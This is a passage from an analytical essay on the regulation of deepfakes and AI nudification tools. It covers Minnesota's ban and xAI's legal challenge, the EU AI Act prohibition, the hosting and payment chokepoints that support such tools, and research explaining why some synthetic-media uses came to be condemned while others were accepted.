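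On 4 September Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed it. He found "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favoured the state, but did not rule on whether the law was constitutional (Law360, *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*). On 2 October a federal appeals court suspended the law while xAI appeals (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026). Its order was one sentence long and gave no reasons (Bot Mutiny, *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals*, 2026). The same court had let Minnesota keep enforcing its election deepfake law because a challenger had waited too long, but delay was evidently not decisive this time.

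Masnick (2026), who dislikes both the apps and Musk, makes the best case against the law. *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* argues that people should shun nudification apps but that Minnesota wrote a bad law against them. It compares the ban with the state's earlier law against sharing private sexual images. In 2020 the Minnesota Supreme Court did not accept that such images fell outside the First Amendment, but it upheld the earlier law because it was narrow. That law covered only people who shared images intentionally and without consent, and it exempted journalism, medicine, science and commercial work. The nudification ban does not mention consent, so it seems to cover a service that lets a man undress a photograph of himself.

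*Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment* (Kosseff, 2026) calls the Minnesota law one of strict liability, meaning that a supplier can be liable without intending the result or being careless. xAI told the appeals court that its image tool has "rigorous protections" against nudifying real people. Even if that is true, it would be no defence under strict liability if one user got through. The state replies that it had to act against a "staggering amount" of child sexual abuse material from products like Grok's. That is a grave problem, but such material was already illegal, and the law isn't limited to it.

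Laws against sharing intimate images still look easier to defend than laws on election deepfakes. Minnesota's ban is in trouble because it regulates the tool without the limits that saved the state's earlier law. Legislators could keep the ban and add a consent exception and a defence for careful suppliers.

### The European ban

Before the EU banned AI that undresses people in photographs, European law mainly addressed how the resulting images spread on platforms, as AlgorithmWatch (2026), a German group that studies automated systems, pointed out in support of a ban. EU negotiators agreed to a ban on 7 May 2026, the day Minnesota's governor signed HF 1606. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds such AI uses to the AI Act's list of prohibited practices, alongside social scoring, and the ban took effect on 2 December.

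The ban covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video, audio or similar material to show an identifiable person's intimate parts or that person in sexually explicit activity. Such systems are legal only with the person's "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent for that generation or manipulation", so agreeing to be photographed is not consent to a nude version of the photograph. A company that sells a tool for making sexual images of consenting adults should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate their consent. A ticked box, which several voice-cloning companies used, would probably not be enough. A separate clause bans systems that make child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent, with exceptions for police work and safety testing where national law allows them.

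The ban applies to suppliers if making such material is the system's intended purpose, as it was for DeepNude. It also applies to suppliers of systems with a wider purpose if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification, and the supplier lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it and correct misuse. Users break the rule only if they use a system for the purpose of making the material. The regulation explicitly allows companies to go on developing the underlying technical ability.

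Try-on apps and medical images remain legal with the person's consent. Cartoons remain legal, as does retouching an existing nude without exposing more of the body. The EU ban also excludes realistic pictures that reveal no intimate parts. Many of the images that caused the Grok scandal showed women in bikinis, so the ban would not have stopped them. British law is broader, since a picture of someone in only their underwear can count as intimate.

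The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Kitson (2026) reports in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that national authorities mainly enforce the ban, but the European Commission supervises AI built into the very large platforms, including X. Michael McNamara, who helped steer the ban through the European Parliament, told Kitson's publication that "now we are stopping it at source", whereas victims previously had to seek a remedy afterwards.

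### What is a reasonable safeguard?

The European rule makes it hard for a company to know in advance whether its safeguards are reasonable. The regulation lists possible measures, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. It calls measures adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of forbidden images. But the binding article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" them, which sounds stricter, and neither passage gives a number. If users had made 1.8 million forbidden requests, a filter that stopped 99.9% of them would still have let 1,800 through. A regulator could judge that filter adequate because of its success rate, or inadequate because of the people harmed.

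The Commission has published draft guidelines and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), a Swedish news item. Companies must therefore obey the rule for at least several weeks before they have the final guidelines, which is poor practice with fines of this size. Still, courts routinely apply standards of reasonable care to drivers, doctors and manufacturers, and a fixed failure rate would soon be out of date. Minnesota's alternative is clearer, but only because no amount of care is enough under it.

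Critics also complain that the ban covers general tools whose makers never thought about nudes. It had to, because a rule limited to purpose-built apps would have exempted Grok, which was making about 85 times as many images an hour as the average leading site. The requirement that the result be foreseeable and reproducible should protect a company from liability for a single freak picture. A more serious problem is that cautious companies will set their filters to refuse too much. The regulation does nothing about wrongful refusals, so an artist or a breast surgeon whose legitimate request is refused has nobody to complain to.

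Banning the tool may also have less effect on the original rogue apps than on companies like xAI. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites known for deepfake pornography and similar material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They report that 50 members were depicted in such material or associated with it, including 46 women, about one in six of the women in the Parliament. The figure includes old search records and pages whose contents may never have existed. They found live fakes of eight members, all women. Another 22 members appeared on what they call gateway pages, which put a politician's portrait or biography next to a link to a nudification tool. These pages need not contain a fake, so a law against making or sharing fakes would not cover them. Minnesota's ban on advertising such tools might, if the courts restore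 it.

Shultz and colleagues point out that most of the harm occurs on small sites, often outside the EU, while the strictest European platform rules apply to the largest companies. The fines are also weaker for small and medium-sized firms, because their cap is the lower of the two amounts, as Jarovsky explains. A nudification site with annual sales of €1 million would face a fine of at most €70,000, and the authorities would first have to find out who ran it.

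## Can a ban hold when the code is public?

The people who run a nudification site may be impossible to trace, but they depend on easily found companies to host the site, list it in search results and process its card payments. These companies matter because agreeing that a tool is harmful is not enough to stop it. Almost nobody has defended DeepNude since its developer withdrew it in 2019, yet Gorwa and Veale found in *Moderating model marketplaces* (2024) that copies were still on GitHub four years later.

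The hobbyists who spoke to Widder and colleagues said that closing one project only sends its users to another. If they are right, the new bans on nudification tools will do little to reduce the abuse.

### The companies that can refuse

*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) maps the services behind AI-made intimate images, from training data to payment processors. Many of the companies involved can refuse to support this use without waiting for a court.

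| Company | What it can refuse to do | Why that may not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Code host, such as GitHub | Store and share a program | People who already have the program can keep running it |
| Model host, such as Hugging Face or Civitai | Store and share a trained model | The same is true of a downloaded model |
| Web host or delivery network | Keep a site online | The operator may find another provider |
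| App store | Distribute an app | A website needs no app store |
| Search engine | List a site | Regular users know the address |
| Advertising network or social media company | Carry a site's advertisements | Operators can pay individuals to recommend the site |
| Payment firm | Process customers' payments | Some customers will pay in cryptocurrency |

For years many of these companies did not refuse. For *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues went through 20 nudification sites as a customer would in the summer of 2024. Nineteen were aimed at pictures of women, and only half mentioned the consent of the person in the picture. Twelve let customers sign in with a Google account, and the sites took payment by card as well as in cryptocurrency. Five resold access to their software so other people could open their own sites. In an article for USENIX,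 the computing association that published the study, the researchers add that some sites paid commissions of up to 50% to people who brought in customers.

A larger audit by the publication Indicator, *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, covered 85 sites. Amazon or Cloudflare, two of the biggest internet infrastructure companies, provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and Google's sign-in worked on 53. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) reports that Apple's and Google's app stores also carried more than 100 nudification apps.

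So many sites share the same few suppliers that most of the trade could be affected at once if those suppliers refused to serve it. But the suppliers also have millions of ordinary customers and have to identify which ones sell fake nudes. Operators also adapt, and *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026), from ISD, a think tank that studies online harms, describes payment arrangements that help them evade enforcement.

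### Judging a file that has many uses

A payment firm can easily judge a business that advertises fake nudes, but a company that hosts code or models has to judge a file, which may have hundreds of uses. Gorwa and Veale point out that a model is hard to judge because it can be both content and a tool. It may contain pictures or facts from its training data, and it can also produce new material.

A host could decide whether to allow a model by looking at what the developer intended, how people have actually used it, or what it could do. Lawyers would recognise these as standards of intent, knowledge and strict liability. The developer's intent is enough to rule out DeepNude. The original face-swapping program had a stated policy against abuse, so it passes on intent but fails on actual use. Stable Diffusion would fail if judged by what it could do, as would nearly every other open-weight image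 model.

Intent is the easiest test to apply, because a moderator can usually judge it from the model's name and description. But the uploader writes both and can use them to hide the model's purpose. Checking how people use a model after downloading it takes investigators, and in 2023 Civitai reportedly had fewer than ten employees.

GitHub was the first to face this problem, when it removed copies of DeepNude in 2019 under a rule against obscene content. Its staff had written that rule with pictures and text in mind. By August 2023 the rule also excluded content "associated with sexual exploitation or abuse". Gorwa and Veale think this wording is broad enough to cover models, but it doesn't specify whether a program should be judged by its purpose, use or potential.

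Hugging Face, the largest general host of AI models, had almost no rules on content until a scandal in 2022. Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher with a YouTube channel, trained a text generator on posts from 4chan's politics board, let it post more than 30,000 messages there, and then uploaded the model. Hugging Face's chief executive first suggested keeping the model online with more warnings but without its public demonstration page. The company then blocked it altogether. "A model is a tool," one user protested, much as the face-swapping hobbyists had. That August Hugging Face published rules for comments and discussions but left the treatment of models open to public debate. In June 2023 it published a single set of rules for both discussions and models, which restricts sexual content made or used without the consent of the people it shows.

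Civitai, a hosting site for image models, opened in November 2022 with terms that its staff had copied from other hosting sites because, they explained, none of them were lawyers. In mid-2023, after users complained about sexual material, the company forbade suggestive pictures of real people and said that their clothes should meet a "conservative high school dress code". But the dress code applied to pictures on the site, so a model trained to reproduce an actress could stay up if its sample pictures were modest, and anyone who downloaded it could make whatever they liked at home. One user, expecting stricter rules, described spending an hour downloading every celebrity model they had saved.

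### Models of real people

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) measured how much that gap in the rules let through. Using public records, it counted 34,439 Civitai models that their uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", with about 14.9 million downloads between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Most were small add-on files that adjust a general image model to reproduce one person's appearance. An add-on does nothing without the general model, which may be unable to produce the person's likeness without it, so neither file looks like a complete tool for abuse.

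The tag didn't guarantee that a person was famous, since one of the people had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram. It also didn't prove sexual use. About 15% of the models also had the tag "sexy" and well under 1% had the tag "nude", though uploaders had good reason to leave those tags off. Download counts don't show how many pictures people made, if any.

The researchers labelled 15,349 image models by hand. They judged that 18% of those on Civitai (1,884 of 10,191) were made to depict real people, compared with 4% on Hugging Face (197 of 5,158). Of the models made to depict real people, 96% depicted women. Hugging Face banned content published without the consent of the people shown, while Civitai had no clear ban on the models themselves. The stricter rule may explain part of the difference, but the comparison is rough because Civitai attracts people who want to make pictures and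 the researchers counted only add-ons there.

Civitai also ran "bounties", in which users paid others to make what they wanted. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) counted 289 requests for deepfakes of women and 31 for deepfakes of men. Most were not openly sexual.

Payment firms and legislators put pressure on Civitai at about the same time. In 2025 its card processors withdrew and it turned to cryptocurrency. It also banned all content depicting real people, a change that *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) describes as complete. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) links its policy changes to the scrutiny companies expected from the Take It Down Act. It is hard to say which pressure mattered more. Civitai had investors and a large public audience, so it had a lot to lose from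 either. Also in 2025, 47 American attorneys general wrote to payment companies about this trade, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*.

About 5,000 of the banned models reappeared on Hugging Face, where removal depends largely on complaints. This partly supports the hobbyists, but 5,000 is only about one in seven of the models that Hawkins and colleagues had counted a few months earlier, when uploaders were adding up to 2,400 a month. Others have surely survived on private computers and on sites that nobody has searched. Still, a stranger looking for a model of a particular woman would have had a harder time finding one.

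### What happened when Mr. Deepfakes closed

The pornography site Mr. Deepfakes had a library of videos and a forum where customers ordered new ones. Han, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace*, collected its public records in October and November 2023. They counted about 43,000 videos, with more than 1.5 billion views, and 830 requests for paid work. Prices in the 58 posts that mentioned one averaged $87.50 and ranged from $1 to $1,500. The site sold its own tokens for cryptocurrency, but many uploaders linked to mainstream services such as PayPal and Patreon.

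The site's rules allowed only celebrities with a minimum number of followers as targets. Of the 1,942 most frequent targets, 271 did not meet that minimum, and the researchers could find no online presence for 29 of them.

On 28 April 2025 the House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act. Mr. Deepfakes lost its service provider and closed a week later, but nobody has confirmed that the act was the reason.

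Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treated the vote and the closure as one event and looked at what happened on three other sites between November 2024 and September 2025. To estimate how many fakes people would have posted anyway, they took a weighted average of weekly posts in each site's other pornographic sections, choosing the weights so that the average followed the section for fakes as closely as possible before the vote. The estimated effect is the gap between that section and the average after the vote. They then ran the same calculation on the other sections, where nothing special should have happened, and ranked the results by how sharply each section diverged from its average. They withheld the names of two of the sites.

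| Section | Average gap after the vote, posts a week | Rank among sections compared |
|---|---|---|
| Site A, fakes | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| 4chan, requests | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |
| Site B, "AI-generated" | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Site B, "Fakes" | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Site B, "Celebrities" | −65 | 8th of 48 |

The 4chan section takes several kinds of requests, so the researchers read the opening posts of 1,000 threads and found that 86% asked for AI-made sexual images of real people. Most of these people seemed to be private individuals, whom users often described as girlfriends, wives, colleagues or classmates.

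Activity on these sites clearly did not collapse. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that it moved there from elsewhere, but their figures support this less well. They counted posts and could not tell whether former Mr. Deepfakes users wrote them. Site A's rise began in mid-March, six weeks before the vote and around a deadline under Britain's new online safety law. 4chan was offline for 11 days in April, which makes its baseline less reliable. AI image tools were also spreading quickly, and the growth of other kinds of pornography is a poor guide to how fast a new kind would have grown on its own.

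The total is also uncertain. From its opening to late 2023, Mr. Deepfakes gained an average of about 140 videos a week, far fewer than the extra posts on Site A alone. But the counts are hard to compare, because a forum post may hold a single picture, while a video could take days to make. Nobody has measured whether people now watch more or fewer fakes.

The study shows that a new law and one famous closure did not frighten people away from these sites. There was hardly any enforcement, so the study can't show what effect it would have. The researchers saw no sign that the sites were removing material, and the act did not require it until May 2026. The next month the US Justice and Homeland Security departments used the act to seize the domain names of two sites that posted fakes of famous women, according to Malwarebytes' *Deepfake posting sites depicting famous women taken down by feds*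 (2026).

### How much difference an obstacle makes

The hobbyists are right that nobody can recall public code, but most abuse depends on more than having a copy. A ban may also do more than move people to another site. Mr. Deepfakes opened in the month that Reddit banned r/deepfakes, but Han and colleagues report that it attracted relatively little activity until 2021, when interest in sexual deepfakes rose generally. The ban may have delayed wider abuse of women by about three years, although the clumsy software of the time probably helped.

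Production was also concentrated among 657 users, about 0.1% of the site's accounts, who uploaded more than 95% of the videos. Discouraging a few hundred people could therefore have removed most of the supply. Some of them were open to discouragement. One staff member complained that laws and the policies of sites like Patreon made it hard to earn money from fakes. Another, when members asked about a possible federal ban, said a ban would let them quit without feeling bad and take up a hobby they could talk about. These forum remarks are not evidence that anybody stopped.

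The evidence on cutting off money is less encouraging. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro review earlier research on other kinds of harmful content and find that sellers usually switch to smaller advertising networks, cryptocurrency or payments outside the platform. But that research is mostly about committed sellers. A 15-year-old who wants to humiliate a classmate depends on a search result, a sign-in button and a card payment, and he may well give up if he has to buy cryptocurrency first.

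*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) reports that diffusion models and paid services now require almost no expertise. Members of Mr. Deepfakes answered 81% of technical questions, half of them within about three and a half hours, and that help ended when the site closed. Customers of a nudification site never needed it. Refusing technical support, as the leaders of the face-swapping project did, therefore does little against the newer tools, but denying those tools hosting, listings and card payments could do a good deal. This is a reasonable inference from how the sites work, but no study has yet tested it on a large scale.

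Companies that can refuse to host abusive tools can also refuse to host others. In 2023 Hugging Face removed a model that apparently let users make China's leader, Xi Jinping, sing whatever they liked. It cited the licence of the underlying software, which prohibited political activities, and later said that the removal request had come from the rights holder. Gorwa and Veale could not establish whether officials were behind it. A Beijing industry body had made similar demands of GitHub in 2021, but GitHub apparently did not remove the programs worldwide.

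Gorwa and Veale doubt that hosts should enforce whatever licence a developer writes. They suggest that hosts set out in advance what evidence a complaint must contain, such as proof of what a model can produce or how people have misused it. A woman who found a model of herself would then know what to send, and a satirist could see the basis of a complaint against him.

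## What decided the outcome in each case?

Hosts and payment firms can make a ban more effective, but their involvement does not explain why people wanted to ban fake pornography and not the face-swapping that made Tom Hanks look young. The two uses rely on closely related software.

Six differences between the cases might explain the outcomes. Some uses had identifiable victims who could say they had been hurt. Some fitted an existing legal category. Some had organised buyers, companies or institutions that openly wanted the use and would argue for it. Rule-makers could separate the harmful use from the tool in some cases but not in others. Some uses had to pass through a chokepoint where they could be blocked. Some became notorious through an event that people felt they had to respond to.

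| Capability and use | Outcome by late 2026 | Identifiable victims | Existing legal category | Organised buyers | Harmful use separable from tool | Chokepoint | Triggering event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual face-swaps | Harm | Yes | Partly: rules on real intimate images | No | Yes | Websites, payment firms | Press reports, 2017–18 |
| Face replacement in film | Legitimate | No, if the actor agrees | Yes: contracts, likeness rights | Yes: studios | Yes, by consent | Studios, through union agreements | Actors' strike, 2023 |
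| Election deepfakes | Disputed | Partly: candidates | Weak: free speech protects many of them | Yes: campaigns | Poorly: satire looks similar | Platforms, which federal law shields | New Hampshire call, 2024 |
| Scam calls | Harm | Yes | Yes: fraud, robocall law | No | Yes | Phone carriers, for robocalls only | New Hampshire call, 2024 |
| Licensed voices | Legitimate | No | Yes: contracts, likeness rights | Yes: publishers, record labels | Yes, by consent | Companies that sell cloning | Imitation Drake song, 2023 |
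| Image generation as such | Legitimate | Only a diffuse group | None that forbids it | Yes: software companies | Mostly | None since the first free models | Stable Diffusion, 2022 |
| Training on artists' work | Disputed | Yes | Contested: copyright | Yes: AI companies | No | Companies that train models | Lawsuits, 2023 |
| Nudification | Harm | Yes | Partly: laws on intimate images | No | Not in purpose-built apps | Hosts, app stores, payment firms | School cases, 2023; Grok, 2026 |

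Some of these entries are debatable. Supporters of a candidate ridiculed in an attack ad see her as a victim, while others consider her a legitimate target. The New Hampshire call was meant to keep voters at home and did not cost anyone money, but it led to the main federal ruling on cloned voices in phone calls.

No single factor matches the outcomes, but two together do. The uses that came to be treated as harms had identifiable victims and no organised buyers. Those that became legitimate had organised buyers and, at most, a diffuse group of victims. Both disputed uses had buyers and people who objected on their own behalf. The fit is suspiciously neat, because whoever fills in a table of these cases already knows how each one turned out, so each factor needs testing separately.

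### Victims were not enough

Sexual face-swaps had identifiable victims from the beginning. Samantha Cole's first article named Gal Gadot in December 2017, yet Congress did not make it a crime to publish such videos until May 2025. The injury stayed much the same, so the change in victims better explains why the law took more than seven years. The first targets were actresses, and the forum's own rules treated fame as a reason to allow the videos, but by 2024 the witnesses were schoolgirls.

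Training AI on artists' work also has identifiable victims. Users typed Greg Rutkowski's name into tens of thousands of prompts, but courts have still not decided whether anyone wronged him. A woman shown in a fake nude does not have to prove a loss, because the picture itself is the injury, whereas an illustrator has to show that a company copied her work without a valid legal excuse. Judges disagree over whether competition from millions of generated pictures counts against the company.

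The kind of harm also affects which remedies make sense. Labels became the usual answer to faked news photographs, but a label does little for the woman in a fake nude. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of AI risks written for governments, notes that identifying intimate images as AI-made does not necessarily prevent the harm.

Victims seem to be necessary for a use to be treated as a harm, at least in these cases. Election deepfakes caused as much alarm as any other use in the table, but American courts want a state to show some injury beyond the falsehood itself, and legislators have struggled to name one.

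### What an old category can do

The New Hampshire call is close to a controlled comparison because the same recording fell under two kinds of law. As a robocall, it came under a 1991 statute, and the FCC took only 18 days to declare that a cloned voice is "artificial". As an election deepfake, it fell under a new class of state laws, several of which judges have since blocked or struck down on free-speech or platform-liability grounds. The comparison is imperfect because a small commission can move faster than a legislature, and the FCC had opened its inquiry two months before the call.

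In 2019, Virginia extended its existing ban on sharing real intimate images to cover deepfakes, including sexual face-swaps. Congress had no such criminal ban to extend, so it had to write one.

An old legal category does not always help the injured party, though. Copyright is much older than robocall law, yet illustrators who rely on it have spent nearly four years in court without a decision on the main question. Copyright has limits, including fair use and the rule that nobody owns a style. Robocall law worked quickly partly because it had few exceptions and hardly anyone wanted to use them.

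An existing category mostly affects how quickly people come to treat a use as harmful or legitimate, and which way they go depends on the category. Satire is also an old category, and it protects the makers of election deepfakes.

### Who wanted to buy it

DeepNude and ElevenLabs both caused scandals within days of opening to the public. DeepNude's developer withdrew it, while ElevenLabs restricted cloning to paying customers and kept growing. One reason for the difference is that publishers and video makers found ElevenLabs useful.

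The outcome depended on whether a tool's users could defend it publicly, not on how many it had. Nudification sites had 24 million visitors in a single month of 2023, far more than most voice-cloning companies could have hoped for at the time, but none of those visitors was going to defend the sites to lawmakers. Film studios could explain in public why they wanted face replacement, and they had lawyers to negotiate the terms with a union.

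A use's reputation may have decided whether it found organised buyers, rather than the reverse, because respectable companies avoid a use that is already disgraceful. Pornhub is the best evidence for this. It earned money from traffic, and sexual face-swaps brought traffic, so it was the obvious organised buyer in early 2018. Instead, it announced a ban, saying the videos were non-consensual. Their bad reputation came first and kept Pornhub from becoming a buyer. Similarly, the best-known film uses came after Reddit had banned pornographic face-swaps but not others.

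Buyers of AI-generated media can't guarantee its acceptance either. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, even though legislators from the same parties had already passed laws restricting such ads. The challengers to those laws in court were mostly a parody maker, X and a few local politicians, not the biggest spenders.

### Tools, chokepoints and scandals

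Sexual face-swaps and nudification cause nearly the same harm, but rule-makers treated the software differently. Reddit banned sexual face-swap videos but left open the forum for FakeApp, a face-swapping program. The EU and Minnesota targeted companies that supply nudification tools. The rules differed because face-swapping had other uses and DeepNude, a nudification app, had none. Whether a harmful use can be separated from the tool therefore affects what a rule targets more than it affects whether people see a harm.

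The Minnesota case shows how separate those two questions can be. *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban* (Klasfeld, 2026) quotes the district judge as saying that the state had legislated "democratically and nearly unanimously" against an "undisputed" harm. xAI did not dispute the state's interest in curbing such images, but it objected to a rule against the tool. An appeals court has suspended the law while it considers that objection. Masnick adds that people's disapproval of these apps is still catching up with the technology, and that a badly drafted law does not speed this up.

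Training on artists' work is also inseparable from the tool, but here that had the opposite effect. Everyone who uses Stable Diffusion benefits from the pictures that trained it, so an order against the training could take the software away from all of them, including photographers who only want to extend a strip of sky. When a harm is inseparable from a tool, people have to give up the tool or accept the harm, and the choice depends heavily on who already relies on the tool.

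Chokepoints had less effect on whether people accepted a technology than the hobbyists expected. The code for face-swapping was public by 2018, and Stable Diffusion was public from the day of its release, but people accepted image generation and condemned sexual face-swaps. Public code was therefore not enough to make people accept a technology. The lack of a chokepoint probably did help image generation a little, because once the model was on so many home computers, a demand to abolish it sounded futile. Elsewhere, a chokepoint mainly decided who paid. The phone company that carried the New Hampshire call settled for $1 million, while the man who planned the call said he would pay nothing.

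Triggering events affect timing only when somebody has a rule ready. DeepNude was a scandal in June 2019, and Europe's ban on tools like it came into force seven years later. Grok's scandal began in late December 2025, and EU negotiators agreed to a ban the following May. Minnesota's bill was nearly a year old when the Grok scandal broke, and Britain had announced its own plan days before X added the edit button. Triggers are also easy to choose in hindsight. A Telegram tool had been used to make fake nudes of about 104,000 women by the summer of 2020, but far fewer people remember that than remember the 20 or so girls in Almendralejo.

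### Did the software decide?

A rival explanation is that the technology itself decided the outcome, and people only caught up with what it could do. Pinch and Bijker set out to refute this kind of explanation, but some later scholars think they went too far. Leonardi and Barley (2010), in *What's Under Construction Here?*, reviewed research on how organisations adopt computers and concluded that scholars had played down both power relations and the physical properties of machines because they were anxious to avoid technological determinism, the idea that technology drives social change by itself.

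The outcome depended partly on how the tools worked. Early face-swapping needed hundreds of photographs of a person, which limited its targets to famous people. Nudification needed only one, so classmates became targets too, and their testimony persuaded legislators to act.

Tools with the same properties received opposite verdicts. Photoshop's Generative Fill and a nudification app, for example, both paint over a selected part of a photograph. *Engaging with deepfakes*, by Vasist and Krishnan, lists fraud and fake pornography as uses of deepfakes, alongside bedtime stories read in a copy of a parent's voice and the recreation of a murder victim to help catch the killer. The paper belongs to a tradition called the social shaping of technology, which holds that a technology has real properties but that these do not determine the result.

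Philip Brey's *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology* distinguishes strong social constructivism, which includes SCOT, from milder versions. The strong version rules out explaining an outcome by what a machine can really do, which milder versions allow, because the fact that a machine works also needs explaining. The evidence on these three capabilities favours the milder versions. It is hard to explain the nudification laws, for example, without mentioning that one photograph is enough to make a fake nude.

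### Was it a moral panic?

Perhaps the laws were a reaction to fear that had little to do with the danger. The sociologist Stanley Cohen introduced the idea of a moral panic in 1972. In a moral panic, public figures condemn some group or behaviour as a threat to society's values, and the controls they introduce often outlast the alarm. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French study of how people respond to fake news, lists five indicators that Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda proposed for recognising a moral panic: concern, hostility, consensus, disproportion and volatility.

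Election deepfakes meet at least three of the criteria for a moral panic. People were concerned and largely agreed, with 85% of Americans in one 2026 poll expecting AI content to spread misinformation about the midterms. The concern was also out of proportion to anything that happened in 2024 or 2026. *Generative Propaganda* mentions scholars who compare the fear with earlier panics over deceptive media, and points out that lists of political deepfakes often count harmless and even useful examples, which makes the problem look bigger. Hostility is harder to find, because the alarm was mostly about software rather than a despised group of people. Nor was the worry volatile, as it has lasted since 2018, and the number of states with laws kept growing after the feared disruption did not happen in 2024.

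Sexual fakes don't fit an account of exaggerated alarm, because they caused too little alarm for most of the period. In 2018 and 2019, reporters speculated about fake videos of presidents while sites specialising in sexual deepfakes drew millions of views. Deeptrace's figure of 96% probably overstated pornography's share of deepfakes, but nobody has shown that the women depicted exaggerated what happened to them. Fear of scam calls using cloned voices rests on a few memorable cases, and the official figures are too poor to show whether it is excessive.

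Grady and Castro (2023), in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, argued that exaggerated fears of generative AI had produced a "tech panic" and that lawmakers should pause new rules on the technology until the hysteria passed. This advice has held up fairly well for election laws, but it would have been bad for sexual images, because the school cases and Grok were still to come and existing laws did not cover the people who supplied the tools.

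The panic explanation gets some support from research on who worries most. In *Does "distance lend enchantment"?*, Denia and Durant (2026) ran focus groups in the United States and found that people closer to deepfake technology had more positive and more nuanced attitudes to it. Familiarity may calm people down, or people who like a technology may seek it out, and focus groups can't separate the two. Familiarity also doesn't make people right. In 2018 the members of r/deepfakes knew the technology better than almost anyone, yet their best argument was that the videos were clearly fake.

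*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) describes a different sort of panic, in which the leaders of AI companies warn loudest of catastrophe. On this view the warnings serve as advertising, because a product that could end civilisation must be powerful. Little of this happened with face-swapping, voice cloning or image generation. Lyrebird came closest when it promoted voice cloning with imitations of presidents, and OpenAI drew attention to Voice Engine by explaining why it would not release it. But the alarm over fake pornography and election deepfakes came mostly from reporters, academics, politicians and the women affected, none of whom was selling the software.

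### Did anyone measure the harm?

Measured harm did not decide the outcomes. Illustrators have one of the few careful estimates of loss in any of these cases, the 17% fall in freelance design postings, but they have only opt-out tags and a long lawsuit to show for it. More than 30 states have laws on election deepfakes, although the best evidence suggests that these deceive people no more than other false reports do.

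The same mismatch appears within fraud. In 2025 Americans reported losing more than a hundred times as much to AI-related investment scams as to AI-related calls from a supposed relative in distress, yet public warnings have focused on the calls. It was September 2026 before the FTC asked whether to act on the advertisements that help impersonators find victims.

Legislators often acted without numbers. In 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* still relied on Deeptrace's count from mid-2019 for the share of deepfakes that are pornographic, and said that research on the effects on individuals would take much longer. Congress passed the Take It Down Act that year after hearing from witnesses. For this kind of harm a few witnesses were probably enough, because no survey is needed to show that a 14-year-old should not have to see fake nudes of herself.

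Counting mattered in one case, that of Grok. Estimates that it was producing thousands of sexualised images an hour appeared within about two weeks of the new button, and governments cited the scale of the problem as they opened investigations. The estimates were rough, but they came early and from several independent sources. They revealed the large scale of what could have passed for a few ugly posts. Measurement can therefore speed up a decision when people already agree that something is wrong, but it has done little to create that agreement.

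### Who could make themselves heard

The most serious rival explanation is that the stronger side won. Hans Klein and Daniel Kleinman make this case against SCOT in *The Social Construction of Technology* (2002). They argue that SCOT treats social groups as equal and assumes that all of them took part. It can describe how the groups agreed and which meaning prevailed, but it can't explain why one group's meaning counted for more.

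Klein and Kleinman's best example comes from Bijker's own research on fluorescent lighting. Lamp manufacturers and electricity companies settled on a very bright lamp that kept electricity sales high, instead of another proposed design that would have let consumers buy less. Bijker mentions in passing that the public was not informed, but Klein and Kleinman reply that this needs explaining. A few large companies can organise more easily than millions of households, and the companies controlled who took part in the decision.

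They suggest asking what resources each group had. Economic resources are money and buying power. Political resources are the ability to influence laws and policy. Cultural resources are assumptions a society takes for granted, which a group can appeal to. Technological legacies are older technologies, popular or unpopular, that a group can link to the new one, as the hobbyists did by comparing face-swapping with Photoshop.

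Actors and illustrators both feared that software would copy their work and replace them. Actors had a union that could stop production, and within four months of striking they had a contract that required consent. Illustrators work mostly alone and for different clients, and no illustrators' organisation took part when Shutterstock and OpenAI made their deal. Actors also had an easier claim to make, since a face identifies its owner in a way that a style does not, but organisation must still account for a good part of the difference in outcome.

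Record labels, celebrities and ordinary women differ even more in what they could get done.

Universal had "Heart on My Sleeve" removed within weeks, although copyright did not protect the voices that the song imitated. Less than a year later, Tennessee passed a law that the music industry liked. Bryan Cranston, backed by a union and an agency, got OpenAI to publicly express regret in three weeks. X blocked searches for Taylor Swift's name within days. Elliston Berry's family needed months and help from a senator's office to get fake nudes of her removed from Snapchat. The women in Minnesota whose acquaintance had used an app to make fake nudes of them found that he had apparently committed no crime.

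The speed at which people got help therefore closely follows their resources, but the way the law classed their injury does not. The record labels still have no federal right against voice copies because senators worried about satire, while the bill that Berry's case helped inspire passed the House by 409 votes to 2. Disney has more money than any illustrator, but it has not established in law that unlicensed training is wrong either.

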